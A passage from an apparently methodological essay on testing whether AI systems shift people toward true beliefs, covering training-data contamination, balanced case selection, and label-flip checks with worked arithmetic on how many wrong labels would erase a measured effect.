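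One obstacle is that today's models were trained on text that reveals how these cases turned out. Tests on forecasts that have already resolved have the same problem. Researchers could train a model only on text from before the discovery, though it would differ from the models that people use. They could also disguise a real case by changing the names and details, or write a fictional one in which an invented health agency makes a documented mistake. The outcome of a fictional case can't be in the training data, but the writers have to make the evidence realistic.

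The choice of cases is the other obstacle, because if every consensus in the test turned out to be wrong, a system that always contradicted experts would get a perfect score. Adding an equal number of cases in which the consensus survived would reduce its accuracy to 50%, but if 5% of consensuses are mistaken in practice, it would be wrong 95% of the time in use. The researcher should report the two kinds of case separately, then weight them by how common they are. She should also choose the cases in which the consensus survived from questions where the experts faced serious objections, or the system could pass just by detecting that an objection exists.

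### How many labels would have to be wrong?

A label-flip check measures how many labels would have to be wrong to change a study's conclusion. A researcher can do this without knowing which labels are wrong. She ranks the statements by measured signed shift and reverses their labels one at a time, starting with the largest positive shift, until the average shift reaches zero.

In a study of 50 statements with an average signed shift of +0.10, the shifts total 5.0. Reversing a label turns a shift of +0.25 into −0.25, which lowers the total by 0.50. If ten statements have shifts of +0.25, reversing their labels lowers the total by 5.0, to zero. The effect of ten wrong labels therefore depends on the size and direction of the shifts on those statements.

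| Average measured shift on the ten wrongly labelled statements | Corrected average for the study |
|---|---|
| +0.25 | 0 |
| +0.10 | +0.06 |
| −0.10 | +0.14 |

In the last row, the assistant had moved people toward the truth despite the wrong labels, so correcting them raises its score.

Ten wrong labels out of 50 is an error rate of 20%. That would be surprising for simple facts with good records, but it is plausible for political claims, where disagreement between PolitiFact and the *Washington Post* implied an error rate of roughly 24%. In a study with the same average shift, more labels might have to be wrong to erase the gain. If every statement had a shift of exactly +0.10, it would take 25.

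Comparisons between systems are often more sensitive to wrong labels. Suppose one system averages +0.12 on these 50 statements and another averages +0.10, a total difference of 1.0. If the leader is ahead by 0.25 on each of two statements, reversing those two labels turns each lead into a 0.25 deficit and produces a tie.

The check describes a worst case, since errors will seldom fall on exactly the statements that matter most. But several labels can be wrong for the same reason. The labels on ten statements about masks, ventilation, distance and cleaning might all have relied on WHO's account of how COVID-19 spread, so one mistake in that account could make all ten wrong. The researcher should therefore also reverse labels that share a source as a group.

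The ranking shows which labels most need rechecking, ideally by someone who uses different sources and hasn't seen the scores. A developer might prefer to recheck only the statements on which its system did badly. Correcting the wrong labels found there would raise the score but leave in place the errors that had inflated it.
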